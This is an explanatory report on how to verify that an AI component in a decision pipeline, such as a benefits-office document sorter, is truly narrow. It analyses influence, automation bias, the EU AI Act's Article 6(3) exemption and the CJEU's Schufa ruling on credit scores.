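# Verifying that an AI component is narrow when it sits inside a larger decision pipeline

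## What it means for a component to be narrow

Banks, employers, benefits offices, courts and hospitals use artificial intelligence to help make decisions about people. The European Union's data protection supervisor names social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit approval as areas where organisations increasingly rely on automated decision-making (EDPS, 2025). Often the AI does only one step, such as reading a letter, producing a score or sorting a queue, and other software and people do the rest. A *pipeline* is a sequence of steps, some performed by software and some by people, that ends in a decision about a person. A *component* is one AI system or module that performs one step. The *decider* is the person who makes the final decision, such as a judge, caseworker, radiologist or recruiter.

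Several laws regulate a component less strictly when its part in the pipeline is small. For example, the EU AI Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) lists these as two of the four conditions for exemption. The word "narrow" tends to have two different meanings, so anyone checking a claim that a component is narrow needs to know which one is meant.

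### A small task and a small influence

A *narrow task* is a task with a small, well-defined output, such as sorting documents into fixed folders. *Influence* is how much final decisions would change if the component's output were different or absent. An engineer can establish that a task is narrow by looking at the component alone, but influence depends on everything downstream, including what the next program does with the output, how rushed the decision-maker is, and whether the decision-maker can learn the same fact another way.

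The breadth of a component's task doesn't determine how much influence it has on decisions. A system that writes a forty-page assessment of every applicant has a broad task, but it has no influence if nobody opens the assessments. A program that only outputs yes or no has a very narrow task, yet if a "no" ends the application, the program decides the outcome for every applicant it rejects.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) formalizes influence using the example of judges. Each judge *k* has a default decision function, λₖ, which maps what the judge can observe about a person to the decision the judge would make without an algorithmic aid. When the aid is present, its prediction implies a recommended decision, and another term measures how strongly the judge relies on the aid at that moment. The aid's influence in a case is the difference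 between the judge's decision with the aid and the default decision. Because reliance depends on the judge and the case, the same software can have a large influence in one courtroom and almost none in another.

Officials have confused the two claims. In early 2025, US government guidance imposed extra safeguards on AI whose output served as "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* criticises how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied that phrase, because the department often appears to have concluded that a tool did not affect rights if a human reviewed its output. One DHS system has the very narrow task of telling people, animals and vehicles apart at the border. But its purpose is to start a chain of events in which agents locate, stop and detain people, and its influence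 is not small just because an agent looks at the output first.

Where a component begins and ends is also partly a matter of choice. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) point out that a content-moderation service looks like one component to an outside auditor and like several (a model, some filters, a review queue) to someone with internal access. A provider can therefore make almost any task look narrow by dividing the pipeline into small enough parts. Neumann and Singh give the hypothetical example of a workplace support chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier returns "crisis", and the exchange ends with a formal report on file. Each step has a modest output, so checking the steps one at a time can miss what they do together. The paper argues for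 a kind of audit and reports no measurements.

### Four routes to a decision

A component that never makes a decision can still shape one by changing what the decider sees. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, part of DHS, has such a tool, the Evidence Classifier, which tags individual pages in immigration files so that officers need not scroll through hundreds of unlabelled pages to find a birth certificate. According to DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), it saved about 24 million page scrolls between September 2021 and May 2022, or some 13,348 hours at two seconds a page, and the share of cases that officers decided within 30 days rose from about 30% to 58%. These figures measure speed, and there is much less evidence about errors. Cozen O'Connor's law firm alert *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* notes that the agency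 has published no error rate, and relays reports from lawyers whose clients received requests for documents they had already filed. These reports are anecdotes, and either mis-tagged pages or a tired officer would explain the requests.

More obviously, a component can influence a decision by suggesting an answer, such as a risk score, a recommended grade or a draft decision. Two habits of mind matter here. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking. The standard definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring advice, separates errors of commission (following a wrong suggestion) from errors of omission (overlooking a problem because the system raised no alarm). The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both. *Anchoring* is the pull of a first number or suggestion on a later judgement. It doesn't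 require trust in machines, since even an irrelevant number can have this effect.

The difference between automation bias and anchoring affects what a researcher can count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which deals with both in computational pathology, describes a measure of automation bias based on cases where a person first reached the right answer and then gave it up for the system's wrong one. This measure works when people commit to an answer before they see the system's output. If they see the suggestion first, there is no earlier answer to compare with, and an anchored judgement looks like an independent one.

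A suggestion does not always influence a decision, and a score alone does not show how much influence it has. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) contrasts automation bias with its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, where people distrust a system and ignore it even when it is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

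When a component removes cases before anyone sees them, human psychology has no bearing on how those cases are decided. A recruiter may judge every CV she sees independently and still have no say over the ones a filter has already rejected. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, raise a version of this problem for European data protection law, which has special rules for solely automated decisions. They point out that a process may generally involve people yet run automatically for some of those it affects. An accurate description of the typical case would then leave out the people with the most reason to complain.

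Finally, a component can set how much scrutiny a case gets. DHS's *DID(IT)* catalogue entry describes the US immigration service's IMPACT engine, which scores risk factors in benefit requests while staff prepare the cases for interview. The agency uses the results to work out what resources each case needs. Such an engine need not assess who should get the benefit. Still, closer reading tends to turn up more problems, so two identical applications can have different outcomes because staff spent an extra hour on one. Sometimes the extra attention is what the person needs. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model that flags benefit claimants' online messages when the words may indicate a risk of harm, so that case managers answer those messages sooner. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* explains that case managers can add or remove flags once they have reviewed a message. Errors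 in a tool like this are likely to harm people whose messages aren't flagged.

### A document sorter, worked through

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications in a year and uses an AI only to sort the attachments into medical, income and housing folders. The AI does not score applications, recommend decisions or remove anyone from the queue. In 200 of the files, it puts a key piece of evidence in the wrong folder and the caseworker does not find it. Caseworkers grant 70% of claims when they see the evidence and 40% when they do not. Assume that without the AI, caseworkers would have looked through the whole file and found all the evidence, and that correct filing saves time but does not change decisions.

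Caseworkers would have granted 140 of those 200 claims if they had seen the evidence, but they grant only 80 without it. The misfiling therefore causes 60 refusals and lowers the whole office's grant rate from 70% to 69.4%. A manager could fairly call that drop of 0.6 percentage points tiny. It is the *average effect*, which is the difference in the rate of a decision between cases with and without the component's output.

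Now suppose that the sorter struggles with handwriting, and that 150 of the 200 misfilings fall on the 500 applicants who sent handwritten papers.

| Applicants | Number | Misfiled | Refusals caused | Fall in grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten papers | 500 | 150 | 45 | 9 points |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 50 | 15 | about 0.16 points |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 60 | 0.6 points |

The task is as narrow as before and the average is unchanged, but the chances of people with handwritten papers now fall more than fifty times as much as everyone else's. The caseworkers showed no automation bias, since they refused claims that, as far as they could see, lacked support. The sorter handled 98% of files without losing key evidence, a rate that would look respectable in a procurement document.

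An experiment might not catch it either. A *withholding test* hides the component's output in randomly chosen cases and shows it in the rest. If the office split its 10,000 applications in half this way, the two grant rates would typically differ by about 0.9 points by chance, which is more than the effect across all applications. Among the 500 handwritten applications, the typical chance difference is about 4 points, so a true effect of 9 points has a slightly better than even chance of being statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but only if someone thinks to analyze those applications separately.

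The average effect can also understate the *flip rate*, which is the share of individual cases whose decision would change if the component's output were withheld. In the example both are 0.6%, but only on the assumption that missing evidence never helps an applicant. If it sometimes does, for instance because the lost page is a bank statement that reveals savings, then as many as 120 of the 200 applicants could lose a grant they would otherwise have had, while 60 others gain one. The net change would still be 60 and the average effect 0.6 points, but 180 decisions would have flipped, or 1.8% of the total.

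*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves the general result. Let *p* be the rate of good outcomes without some change and *q* the rate with it. Among people who look alike in the data, the fraction whom the change makes worse off is between max(*p* − *q*, 0) and min(*p*, 1 − *q*). With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.4, the range is 0.3 to 0.6, which is the 60 to 120 people above. More data will not close this gap, even from a perfect experiment, because nobody observes the same case decided both ways, but recording more about each person can narrow it. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows that the lowest possible share of people harmed can be above zero even when the average effect within a subgroup is favourable.

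Assumptions can make an estimate of harm more precise. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) counts a decision support system as harmful to an individual if the decider would have made a worse decision about that person with it than without it. The paper shows that this harm can be determined from data if people's responses to the tool satisfy a monotonicity condition. This assumption plays much the same role as "missing evidence never helps" does for the sorter, and it may not hold in a given office. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) makes a related point about treatments that help through one mechanism and hurt through another, as a cancer drug may do. The sorter could easily have both effects, with thousands of people getting a faster answer and 60 getting the wrong one.

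### What a check could consist of

The easiest way to verify that a component is narrow is to check a document that describes it. One example is DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a public record of two tools that read about 25,000 scanned letters a day. One labels letters by theme, such as a change of address, and the other flags people who may be vulnerable. DWP states that the system does not make or influence decisions about entitlement, and it marks appeals as not applicable. The tests it describes only check how well the tools classify letters. They used at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters, followed by daily manual review of live outputs. On influence, DWP says only that it expects staff to assess each document case by case, and it does not compare what happened to claimants whose letters were labelled correctly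 and incorrectly. Readers therefore have to take the claim about influence on trust, though it may well be true, especially as the older casework processes remain in place.

DHS revised its AI inventory in July 2026 and withdrew the "high-impact" label from several tools. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS explained one withdrawal by saying the tool's outputs were not a principal basis for any decision. For another tool, DHS gave no reason and erased the risk-management entries it had previously filled in. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from the US government's personnel office (OPM), sets a stricter standard. Human oversight does not by itself take a tool out of the high-impact class, and an official has to review the supporting data independently and evaluate the reasoning.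 An agency can state on a form that officials do this, but whether they do depends on how they work in practice.

Inspecting the design reveals more, because an inspector can check where the output goes, whether it can remove a case, and whether the decider can still reach what the component set aside. For the invented sorter, this would show that the lost evidence is still in the file, one folder away, but not how many caseworkers look there. If several companies built the pipeline, the inspector may not be able to trace the whole design because, as Neumann and Singh observe, each party can generally see only the parts it manages, and some connections form only while the system runs.

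The remaining option is to measure the component's effect by comparing decisions made with and without its output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that it is unclear how anyone would prove that an AI system did not influence a human decision. For groups of cases, this comparison is the closest thing to such a proof, but individual cases are harder. The invented office refuses 195 of its 500 applicants with handwritten papers, 45 of them because of the sorter. A large enough test could estimate that number, but someone would have to reopen the files to identify the 45 applicants.

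## The European Union's exemption for narrow and preparatory AI

If the invented benefits office were in the European Union, the company that sells the document sorter would decide for itself whether the sorter has to meet the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include employment, public benefits, migration and the courts. High-risk systems are legal, but the Act places obligations on both the *provider*, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, who uses it.

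The *Article 6(3) exemption* lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though its use is listed in Annex III. The provider has to show that at least one of four conditions holds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) gives the most detailed account of these conditions and calls the exemption the filter mechanism.

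The Commission missed its original deadline of 2 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, says the Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not include adoption of the guidelines in its list of the latest official steps under the Act as of 24 November, so the draft remains the text to work from. The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

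The four conditions describe tasks, but the exemption in Article 6(3) is based on the idea that an exempt system does not *materially influence* the outcome of a decision. Recital 53, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, defines this as having no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making. The European Commission explains that a system that meets one of the conditions "typically" has no such influence. So if the provider shows that the task is narrow, the law presumes that the system does not materially influence the decision.

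It is unclear whether anyone can rebut that presumption. The Commission states that risk is not assessed separately from the four conditions, and that a system meeting one of them may qualify even though certain risks remain, which a provider could cite to defend its use of the exemption. But in the same paragraph, the Commission tells readers to interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the decision, which a regulator could cite to challenge that use.

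The Commission is firmer about human review and does not let a provider avoid the high-risk class just by adding a person to the process. This rules out the reasoning DHS often appears to have used. Human involvement matters only as evidence about the task, for example if it helps to show that the system only prepares a file.

### Four kinds of task

Recital 53's examples of narrow procedural tasks are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The European Commission adds the example of a visa-processing system that scans each file, converts it to text for indexing, puts items into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. The system can qualify as long as it does not hide or filter out documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them, label any of them "useful"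 or "less useful", or suggest next steps. Scores and rankings of data that matters to the decision are value judgements, and the Commission expects them to affect the assessment too broadly to count as procedural.

This is one of the easier rules to verify, because an inspector can check most of it by looking at the form of the output. Fixed folders can still carry a value judgement in practice. If caseworkers learn that a folder called "other" rarely holds anything important and stop opening it, "other" becomes a label for less useful documents, even though nobody designed it that way.

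The Commission also suggests that a system could qualify if it flags incomplete forms so that the office can return them to applicants. Even this modest task can end a case. If the tool flagged 500 of 10,000 forms for return and one in ten of those applicants never replied, 50 people would get no decision. Whether the tool caused that depends on what a clerk would have done with the same forms. If all 500 were incomplete, the clerk would have returned them too, and the outcome would have been the same. If 100 of them were complete, about ten people would get no decision because the tool had wrongly flagged their forms.

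A system can also qualify by improving the result of a completed human activity. Recital 53's example is software that improves a text someone has drafted. The European Commission stresses that the legislators wrote "improve" and not "review". The system may refine or verify the work, but the provider must not intend it to produce a materially different result, and the improvement should not change anyone's legal or economic position. A system that flags errors or contradictions in finished work therefore qualifies, but one that checks a decision and offers a substantially different solution does not. The two can be hard to tell apart in use. If a system flags that a refusal contradicts the evidence, the official may well reverse it, and the flag will have changed someone's legal position without the software proposing a different decision.

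Systems that detect patterns in decisions, or departures from those patterns, may play a larger part. Recital 53 gives the example of software that spots inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The Commission describes a similar tool that reviews officials' completed eligibility checks for quality assurance. What these systems find may lead someone to revise the earlier assessment, but only after "proper human review", which must be meaningful and cover both the elements of the original assessment and the system's result.

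This condition depends more than the others on how people behave once the system is running. An observer could test whether review is proper, for example by planting false flags among the real ones and counting how often reviewers overturn a sound assessment. The Commission does not ask for such a test.

The remaining condition covers preparatory tasks, done before the assessment begins. Recital 53 lists indexing, searching, processing and linking, and requires that the output's possible impact on the later assessment be very low. The European Commission gives the example of a system that refers an official handling a benefits case to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. The Commission thinks this could qualify because the system supplies general information and does not analyse the case. That may be optimistic, since software that selects provisions for a particular case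 has to process the details of the case first. The selection may also affect the assessment, because an official who sees only the rules on savings limits is likely to look hard at the applicant's savings.

### Profiling

A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Article 6(3) uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their health, economic situation or reliability. The European Commission notes that simply grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because profiling always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. Rating the risk of a shipment from its container number and route is not profiling, because the system evaluates goods.

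An AI system that profiles people loses the exemption even if they are not the people whose cases are being decided. The Commission gives the example of a recruitment tool that looks for departures from earlier hiring patterns. The tool could otherwise be exempt, but it loses the exemption because it also profiles the recruiters who hold the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics.

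The rule makes a risk score for a defendant, a borrower or a benefit claimant ineligible for the exemption even if every decision-maker ignores it. Legislators chose a test that an inspector can apply mostly from the design, although it sometimes catches a system with no influence. A European version of the letter scanner that DWP uses in Britain would probably have one function that passes the test and one that fails. Its theme labels resemble the visa folders, but its flag for people who may be vulnerable is a judgement about a person.

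### When the component is part of something larger

A provider could try to avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into parts that each look harmless. This is the problem Neumann and Singh raised about where a component begins and ends. To prevent this, the European Commission treats several AI systems as one when their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A module that would be exempt alone loses the exemption if the overall configuration influences key aspects of the decision. The same applies to agentic systems, in which AI programs coordinate and carry out linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

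Assessing the components together makes sense because they can jointly determine a decision even when none does so alone. But the Commission offers no method for determining whether their combined outputs influence a decision, and in agentic systems it can be hard even to trace an error to the step that caused it.

An exception covers procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and that do not structure or feed outputs with a material influence on the examination of a case. The Commission does not define "separable". An engineer might take it to mean that the rest of the pipeline still runs when the component is removed. The document sorter passes that test because a clerk could do its job, even though its mistakes pass to later stages with the file until someone notices that a page is missing.

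The pipeline rule is also hard to reconcile with the condition for preparatory tasks. The Commission accepts indexing and linking as tasks that add structure to the inputs of a later assessment, yet it withdraws the exemption from functions that structure or feed influential outputs. Nearly every preparatory component feeds something that contributes to a decision. If regulators read the rule broadly, the exemption will cover very little in an office that uses several AI tools, but if they read it leniently, providers will again have a reason to split up their systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

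On one sensible reading, the exemption depends on what comes next in the pipeline, because the rule on combined systems concerns several AI systems that work together. If the sorter's folders go to a caseworker, there is only one AI system, and the visa example suggests that it is exempt. If they go to a second AI program that scores eligibility from the contents of the "income" folder, the two form a combined system and the sorter is no longer exempt. A provider that sells the same sorter to both kinds of customer cannot classify it correctly without knowing what each customer plans to connect to it.

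### Distance from the decision

According to the European Commission, whether a task is preparatory depends decisively on its role in the decision-making process and how close it is to the final human decision. An output that gives the official general, supplementary information may be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case cannot be, because it plays a decisive role.

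How close a component is to the final decision is a poor guide to how much it influences the outcome. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants for ten jobs. An early filter removes 800 of them, and a recruiter picks ten of the remaining 200 with the help of a suggested shortlist. If the filter works no better than chance, it will remove, on average, eight of the ten people she would have picked from the full pool, which changes eight of the ten hires. If the shortlist leads her to go against her own judgement for one job in ten, it changes only one hire, even though it is closer to the decision. A more accurate filter would change fewer hires, but the recruiter still could not correct its mistakes, because she never sees the applicants it removes.

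Under other parts of the draft, this filter would not qualify for the exemption, because choosing which applicants to remove is a value judgement and usually profiling too. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the employment rules as treating the analysis and filtering of applications as one high-risk continuum when they may restrict access to jobs. Outside the AI Act, the Court of Justice faced a similar problem in its Schufa ruling, which concerned a credit score that one company produced and another relied on.

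The proximity test therefore matters most for components that make no judgement about anyone but still lose information early in the pipeline. For example, Recital 53 lists searching as a preparatory task, but if a search tool finds only nine of the ten relevant documents in a file, an official who does not know that the tenth exists has no reason to look for it.

### The document sorter under the draft

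Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The sorter's provider might argue that the sorter evaluates nothing and so falls outside Annex III. This would benefit the provider, which would then need no exemption and would not have to write an assessment or register the system. A more cautious provider might instead rely on the exemption in Article 6(3).

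The sorter passes easily because it does almost exactly what the system in the visa example does. It doesn't rank, make suggestions or profile anyone, and a caseworker reads the file afterwards. Yet it causes 60 refusals a year and lowers the grant rate of people with handwritten papers by nine points. Misfiling a page doesn't breach the visa example's condition against hiding documents, even if the page is hidden as a result, because the example concerns what the provider intends the system to do and misfiling is unintended.

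Small changes to the product would alter its legal status, though not always in step with its effect on claimants.

| Version of the sorter | Likely status under the draft | How it could change decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Files pages into fixed folders | Exempt | Caseworkers miss misfiled evidence |
| Files pages for a program that scores eligibility | High-risk, as part of a combined system | Missing evidence distorts the score |
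| Also flags incomplete forms for return | Could be exempt | People who do not reply get no decision |
| Puts the most useful pages first | High-risk, because it ranks evidence | Caseworkers find key evidence sooner, or stop reading too early |
| Recommends granting or refusing | High-risk | Depends on how often caseworkers follow it |

The version that puts the most useful pages first might well prevent many of the 60 refusals, but the provider would have to meet the high-risk rules to sell it. A provider that wants to avoid those rules has a reason to keep selling the version that only files pages.

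### What the provider has to show

The exemption depends on a self-assessment. Before the system goes on the market or into service, the provider must write the assessment down and register the system in an EU database. It must also be able to produce the document whenever a market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products under the Act, asks for it. The European Commission lists four elements:

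- the system's intended purpose
- why the system falls under Annex III
- which of the four conditions applies, and why
- why the system does not profile people

None of these is a measurement of influence, and a conscientious provider could complete all four without watching a single official use the system.

Under the Act, the assessment depends on the provider's intended use, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. According to the European Commission, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. A system also counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. These rules test whether the provider's documents agree with one another. They would expose a company that describes its sorter as clerical in the self-assessment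 while advertising it to benefits offices as a way to spot weak claims, but they would not reveal the trouble with handwriting.

One practical reason to rely on intentions is that the provider has to classify the system before it goes on the market, and the system's influence depends on the office that will use it. A provider could still estimate this influence in advance by giving caseworkers mock files, some sorted correctly and some with the sorter's typical mistakes, and comparing their decisions. The four elements require neither this test nor a reassessment after a year of use, when the benefits office has data on real outcomes.

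If the provider concludes that its system is exempt, the obligations in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems do not apply to the provider or to the deployer, in this case the benefits office. One of these obligations is a fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must complete before they use an Annex III system. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027. If the office had been required to complete such a template for the sorter, an official might have asked which applicants send handwritten papers.

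### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then and the rest were still in development.

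High-risk systems on the market before December 2027 come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A benefits office that already uses the version of the sorter that ranks evidence could therefore keep it until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

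The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement for exempted systems. Parliament and the Council of the EU kept the requirement, which they describe in the regulation's preamble as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But they shortened the registration entry by deleting points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, section B. In the original Act, point 7 was a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not to be high-risk.

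The provider now keeps those grounds in its own file. National authorities can ask for the file, but a claimant's lawyer or a journalist who looks up the sorter in the database will see that the provider relies on the exemption but not why. A benefits office thinking of buying the sorter won't see the reasons either, even though the Commission encourages customers to check the database first.

### Who checks the claim

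Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority may evaluate whether a provider has classified a system correctly and require the provider to correct the problem or meet the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission, the authority can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to get around those rules. A provider that sincerely believed its sorter had no influence therefore seems more likely to face an order to comply than a fine.

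To test the sorter's influence, an authority would need the office's decisions matched to a log of where the sorter put each page, not just the self-assessment. Because the sorter is exempt, the high-risk rules do not require anyone to keep that log. The July 2026 amendments help in some cases. They made the European Union's AI Office the supervisor of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the AI Office can order companies to explain their systems and retain data. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, apparently including a provider's self-assessment.

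In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding obligations on frontier AI rely on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The letter concerns the most powerful general-purpose models, but their criticism applies at least as well to Article 6(3). A regulator can repeat a safety evaluation in its own laboratory, but it needs the cooperation of the office that makes the decisions to check a claim about an AI component's influence on them.

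### Parts from different suppliers

When a pipeline contains several companies' products, someone has to classify the combination. Under Article 25(1), as the European Commission explains, a company or public body takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A software firm that buys the sorter and builds it into an eligibility scorer would therefore have to classify the result, and the sorter's maker would no longer count as the provider of that particular system.

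The European Union amended Article 25(2) in July 2026 to specify how the original maker must help the new provider. The maker must hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. A maker that knew its system had trouble with handwriting would have to disclose it. However, this duty does not apply if the maker has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and such a term is easy to add to a contract.

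Article 25(4) is harder to avoid. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Most free and open-source components are exempt. Breaching either paragraph can now lead to a fine. But Article 25(4) applies only to high-risk systems, and a firm may need its suppliers' information to work out whether its system is high-risk.

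The case is harder when a benefits office buys three tools and connects them itself. Each supplier can truthfully describe its own tool as narrow, and the office may not realise that it has become a provider. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### A test based on failure

The July 2026 amendments set a different test for safety components, which are the route into the high-risk class under Article 6(1). Much like Article 6(3), the new Article 6(1a) starts from the system's task. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, service efficiency or quality control is not a safety component. Under Article 6(1b), however, such a system is still a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The provider's intentions matter because they determine whether a system has a safety function, but they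 do not decide the classification alone.

Article 6(3) has no such override. An equivalent might make a preparatory system high-risk if its failure would change the outcome of people's applications. The document sorter would lose its exemption under that rule. An assessor could establish this without a field experiment, by tracing what happens to a claim when a page is put in the wrong folder. This would not show how many claims go wrong, but it could uncover the problem before the sorter received its first handwritten letter. The drawback is the rule's breadth, because almost any tool that handles evidence can cause a wrong refusal if it fails badly enough, and covering all such tools would leave little of the exemption.

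## The Schufa ruling: when a credit score counts as the decision

Under the AI Act, a component's legal status depends mostly on what its provider intends, but under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) it can also depend on what customers do with the output. The leading case concerns Schufa, a private German company that sells businesses information about people's creditworthiness. Schufa calculates a score, which is the probability that a person will do something, such as repay a loan. It places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has.

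A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after Schufa sent it negative information about her. She asked Schufa what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. Schufa told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors or their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

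OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21) that it could, provided that the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

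### Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU reads this as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't object.

The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, put her case and contest the decision. She also has a right under Article 15(1)(h) to meaningful information about the logic involved, which is roughly what OQ wanted from Schufa.

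### How the Court reached its answer

The CJEU split Article 22(1) into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU interpreted the word broadly, partly because, under the regulation's preamble, a decision "may include a measure" that affects someone significantly. It held that the word can cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The second condition was easily met, since Schufa's scoring is profiling and the Wiesbaden court had already described it as automated in its question. On the third condition, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient, and concluded that the score affects the applicant significantly.

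The CJEU tested whether the calculation of the score was automated, not whether the refusal of the loan was. The bank's staff therefore have no bearing on whether the processing is automated. They matter only at the third condition, where the question is how closely the bank follows the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling as covering banks where people take part in the process but follow the score for almost all credit decisions. That seems right, although the CJEU did not discuss whether an employee had looked at OQ's application. On this reading, a bank employee's sign-off does not take the scoring company outside the ruling if the bank almost always follows the score.

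In support of its answer, the CJEU argued that OQ could be left without an explanation if courts judged each company in the chain separately. Schufa could call its score "a preparatory act" and say that only the bank had made a decision. Schufa would then owe her no explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The bank might owe her one but be unable to give it, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

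The ruling also closes a gap that the CJEU did not spell out. Without the ruling, a bank whose employee approved each refusal could argue that its decision was not solely automated, and then neither company would be bound by Article 22. Businesses could arrange this on purpose, and the CJEU did warn of a risk of circumvention. The ruling prevents this by placing duties on the agency "rather than just on the lender", as Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

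The AI Act deals with divided pipelines by treating connected AI systems as one, while the Schufa test depends on how the bank behaves.

The ruling left open whether Schufa had broken the law. Because the CJEU treated the agency's production of the score as a decision, producing it was unlawful unless an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one German provision, Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, could authorise it. But the court had serious doubts about that provision, partly because it regulates the bank's use of a score and not the agency's production of it. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether Paragraph 31 qualified as an exception, and noted that if it did not, Schufa would be acting without a legal basis.

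### The evidence that banks relied on the score

The ruling depends on a finding about refusals that came from the Wiesbaden court, not the CJEU. When a national court refers a question, the CJEU interprets EU law and the national court establishes the facts. The Wiesbaden court had found that the score normally determines whether and how a business will contract with someone, and that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is insufficient. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this factual finding makes the score a decision.

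In the judgment, the finding comes with no percentage, no number of banks and no comparison with applicants whose scores the bank did not see. It is also close to circular, because a score is "insufficient" only in relation to what a bank requires, and banks can be expected to refuse applicants who fall short. The finding does indicate that banks rarely make exceptions to their own thresholds. That is useful to know, though it may well have been obvious to anyone familiar with German consumer lending.

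A high refusal rate among people with low scores doesn't show that the score caused the refusals. Many of these people will also have low incomes or a history of missed payments, and the bank might have turned them down for those reasons even without seeing the score.

### Two banks and one score

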